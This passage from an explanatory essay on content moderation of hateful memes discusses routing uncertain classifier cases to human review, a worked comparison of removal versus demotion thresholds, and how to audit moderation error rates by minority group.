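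A middling score is also an imperfect sign that a meme needs human review, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about a reclaimed word. The way Lu and colleagues labelled their data suggests a better method. They asked each of two models the same question twice and sent every case with any disagreement to experts. They also had people check 300 cases on which all the answers agreed, since models can make the same mistake. A platform could do the same with memes about minorities and learn from the unanimous cases which jokes its models always get wrong.

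### Milder actions than removal

A platform can also make each mistake less harmful by showing a meme to fewer people, putting a warning in front of it or asking the user to reconsider before posting.

How sure the platform should be depends on the action. Suppose removing a hateful meme prevents a harm of 1 and wrongly removing a harmless one does a harm of 4. Demoting a meme prevents 0.6 if it is hateful and does 0.6 if it is harmless. For a meme with probability $r$ of being hateful, the average benefits are

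$$\text{removal: } r - 4(1-r) = 5r - 4, \qquad \text{demotion: } 0.6r - 0.6(1-r) = 1.2r - 0.6.$$

With these invented values, the platform should leave a meme alone if $r$ is below 0.5, demote it if $r$ is between 0.5 and about 0.89, and remove it above that. If removal were the only option, the cut-off would be 0.8. Demotion therefore spares some harmless memes from removal, but it also limits the reach of harmless memes with $r$ between 0.5 and 0.8, which the platform would otherwise have left alone.

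Tonneau and colleagues recommend reducing the visibility of posts to limit exposure to hate without removing speech. Twitter's policy in 2022 allowed such demotion, but their audit found that violent hateful tweets got no less engagement than comparable tweets. This is weak evidence that Twitter wasn't demoting them, because the researchers had no view counts and measured engagement only ten minutes after posting, so they would have missed any later demotion.

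Software could also rewrite a hateful meme into a harmless one, as *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* proposes. Offering the rewrite as a suggestion that the user can refuse might prevent some careless insults. Rewriting memes automatically would attribute to people things they didn't say, and would remove the point of jokes that were wrongly flagged.

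### Reporting errors by group

To know whether any of these remedies works for minorities, a platform has to measure its errors for each group. It should report both wrongful flags and misses, because a remedy can easily reduce one by increasing the other. For example, the network model that cleared every African-American user would have a perfect score for that group if the platform reported only wrongful flags.

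An audit sample has to include enough harmless memes that name the minority to estimate how often they are wrongly flagged. In the opening example, only 2% of memes are of this kind, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 100 of them and perhaps three wrongful flags. With 1,000 such memes, an auditor could estimate a rate of 3% to within about one percentage point. Finding that many at random would mean labeling about 50,000 memes, so it is far less work to draw a separate sample of memes that name each group. Hateful memes are rarer still, so auditors need to sample high-scoring memes more heavily and then weight the results to correct for it.

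*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audits commercial moderation services and compares their results by target group. One of its measures is AUROC on a set of posts, half about the group and half drawn at random from the whole dataset. This shows whether a service ranks posts about that group less accurately than others. But whether a post is removed depends on the threshold the platform uses, so an audit also needs the error rates at that threshold.

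An audit that sorts memes by the group they mention doesn't measure how a platform treats that group's members. For example, deaf users may post jokes that mention no group, and hearing people also post about deafness. Platforms rarely know who is deaf, so they could ask users to volunteer their moderation history, though those who do may have had worse experiences than most.

The labels in an audit need checking too. Bakalar and colleagues treat human reviewers as if they also had thresholds, and estimate these by comparing reviewers' decisions with more reliable labels. If reviewers need less evidence to call a meme hateful when it names Muslims, an audit based on their labels will count wrongful flags as correct and make the classifier look fair.
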